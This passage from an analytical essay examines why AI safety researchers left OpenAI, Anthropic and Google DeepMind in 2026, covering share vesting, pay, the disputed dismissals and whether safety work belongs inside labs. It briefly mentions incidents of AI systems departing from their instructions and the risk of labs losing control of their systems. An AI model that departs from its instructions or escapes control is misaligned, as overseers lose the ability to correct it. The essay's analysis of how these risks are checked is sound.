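Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention than any of these, but he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined hoping it would be more cautious. He then left the industry.

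Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. On a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years, waiting would have given him $250,000 worth of shares at the original price. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, and if he thought the danger was urgent, he had a reason not to wait. He kept his OpenAI shares, which may be worth a great deal. His decision shows that he was willing to leave despite the money he was about to receive, but not that he would have done the same without savings.

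Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Better conduct by Anthropic alone might not have kept him, because he objected to the race itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

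Joe Benton and Josh Engels are better examples of safety researchers who gave up pay for a mission. Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Engels worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Both told NBC News they were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from their instructions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

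In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says the main reason for leaving was that the public can't see what happens inside the labs. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, and Benton wanted to show that independent checks are possible. A lab can't offer that work at any salary, because its own employees can't check it independently.

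Benton's essay does not mention pay. If Benton had earned Anthropic's average of about $1.28 million, a salary in the middle of METR's range would have been a pay cut of roughly 69 percent. Vested shares could have made that much easier to accept. The two cases show that some researchers will move from a lab to a nonprofit at 2026 pay levels, but not how many would do so before they had savings. Two recruits are a large gain for an organisation as small as METR.

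David Robinson left OpenAI in early October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the culture was "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

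Robinson criticized OpenAI's openly used method of releasing models, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Someone who disagrees with a company's basic approach is hard to keep with money or a small policy change.

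After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Much of the reason is the company's growth rather than heavy turnover. If technical staff grew by 97 percent a year, fewer than one in ten could have been there that long even if nobody had ever left. He would have vested seven-eighths of an ordinary four-year grant by then, so he had much less of his first grant left to lose than Coxon did.

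### Disputed dismissals

On 1 October 2026, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep systems safe (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

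The three dismissed researchers dispute OpenAI's account. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI, was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

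Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Labs need to protect information that could help someone steal a model or attack a system. But outside evaluators depend on staff talking frankly, and colleagues who believe the researchers' account may hesitate to do so. Either way, the dismissals are not evidence that the three wanted to leave.

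An earlier dismissal is also disputed. KFGO reports that in February 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". All of these people would count as departures in a retention rate, as would researchers who resigned for better pay.

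### Moves that nobody announces

News reports can make it seem that most researchers who leave do so over safety, even when few do. People who resign over safety have a reason to tell the public, while those who take a better-paid job usually don't and may prefer that former colleagues not dwell on it. Suppose 100 safety researchers change jobs in a year, ten over safety and 90 for pay, promotion or family reasons. If half of the ten publish an explanation and only two of the 90 do, five of the seven public explanations will be about safety, though only a tenth of the moves were.

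Even safety-motivated departures can go unnoticed for a while. Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before publishing the essay and had planned to write about the decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to publish sooner. The timing of the burst of announcements in September may therefore differ from when people decided to leave.

A few moves toward commercial or capability work are public because the people are well known. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. She left that company in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the same goal that worried Coxon and Benton. Some of her work there may be aimed at safety, so even this move is not clearly a loss to the field.

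The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded to build safe AI without distraction from products, left for Meta in 2025. That year, three researchers also left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. None of the four worked mainly on safety research, but their moves show that people can leave organisations with a public purpose for openly commercial ones.

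Turnover data don't include moves within a lab. Izmailov may have made one, since The Decoder describes him as working on AI reasoning and having spent time on the safety team.

A lab can also change what its safety staff do without losing any of them. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the preparedness team, which had assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that apparently nobody lost a job. Retention could be perfect even if OpenAI now did less safety work or the work had less influence. The company still acted on a warning in August, when it slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities.

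There seems to be no public count of how many safety researchers move between nonprofits, government institutes and labs each year. Training programmes for new safety researchers could produce one at little cost, because they know when each person entered the field and could ask every year about their employer, their main work, and the best offer they had refused. The question about refused offers would help most, since it would produce the kind of data Stern collected from biologists.

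### Whether safety researchers should work inside labs

Safety researchers disagree about whether to work for frontier labs at all, so a count of moves would not show how many were losses. In a post of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave. On that view, a lab that uses rising shares to keep its safety researchers is keeping them from doing more good elsewhere.

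Benton's essay describes the dilemma from the inside without telling everyone to leave. Many safety researchers at labs believe that if their company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place. But if it continues, the researchers may contribute to enormous harm. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, so a researcher who persuades one company to be more careful may only help a less careful one overtake it. An outside evaluator could put pressure on all the labs at once.

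The security researcher Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025 rather than to a university or nonprofit. One reason was that someone inside a frontier lab can influence a model's design before the public uses it. Carlini also felt better suited to technical work than to advising other people's projects. Finally, Carlini could leave a lab job after two months if it went badly, whereas founding a nonprofit would require a long commitment.

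Coxon's departure after four months shows that people sometimes reverse such a decision. But leaving gets more expensive as unvested shares rise in value, and a person's judgement may change over years among colleagues who think the work is justified. A researcher who wants to keep the option of leaving open could decide in advance what would make them go, and tell a friend outside the company what they decided.

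Some evidence suggests that insiders can change what a lab does. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group after researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it, including an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the technology and how fast it was advancing ultimately drove the company's positions. Political pressure was also growing at the time, so the staff may be claiming too much credit.

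An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep top research talent. But as the comparison with Hirschman's railway customers suggested, a lab can ignore the loss of a safety researcher more easily than that of a capability researcher. Safety researchers may therefore depend on sympathetic capability researchers to stay and speak up. That is a good reason to try to persuade colleagues, but a weaker one if those who agree all follow Bengio's advice.

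People who leave publicly can have influence too. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within a day or so, and several people still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew further when chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Few departures will have this much effect. Sharma's and Robinson's warnings got much less attention, and each further resignation is probably less newsworthy than the last.

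How much a move matters also depends on who would otherwise do each job. Suppose safety research does twice as much good inside a lab as at a nonprofit, because access is better. A researcher moves from the nonprofit to the lab, and the nonprofit finds a replacement who is 70 percent as good, so it loses 0.3 of a researcher's work. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone 90 percent as good, it gains only 0.1 of a researcher's work, which does as much good as 0.2 at the nonprofit, and the field is worse off. If that other candidate was only 80 percent as good, the equivalent gain is 0.4 and the field is better off.

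Labs attract so many applicants that the next-best candidate for an ordinary safety job is probably strong, while a small nonprofit may struggle to find any replacement for an experienced researcher. That favours nonprofits and government institutes for people with ordinary outside options, but labs for the rare person who would notice a danger everyone else there would miss, or whom the people in charge would listen to. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that safety work helps a lab sell more powerful models sooner, which is the main reason some researchers would not take a lab job on any terms.
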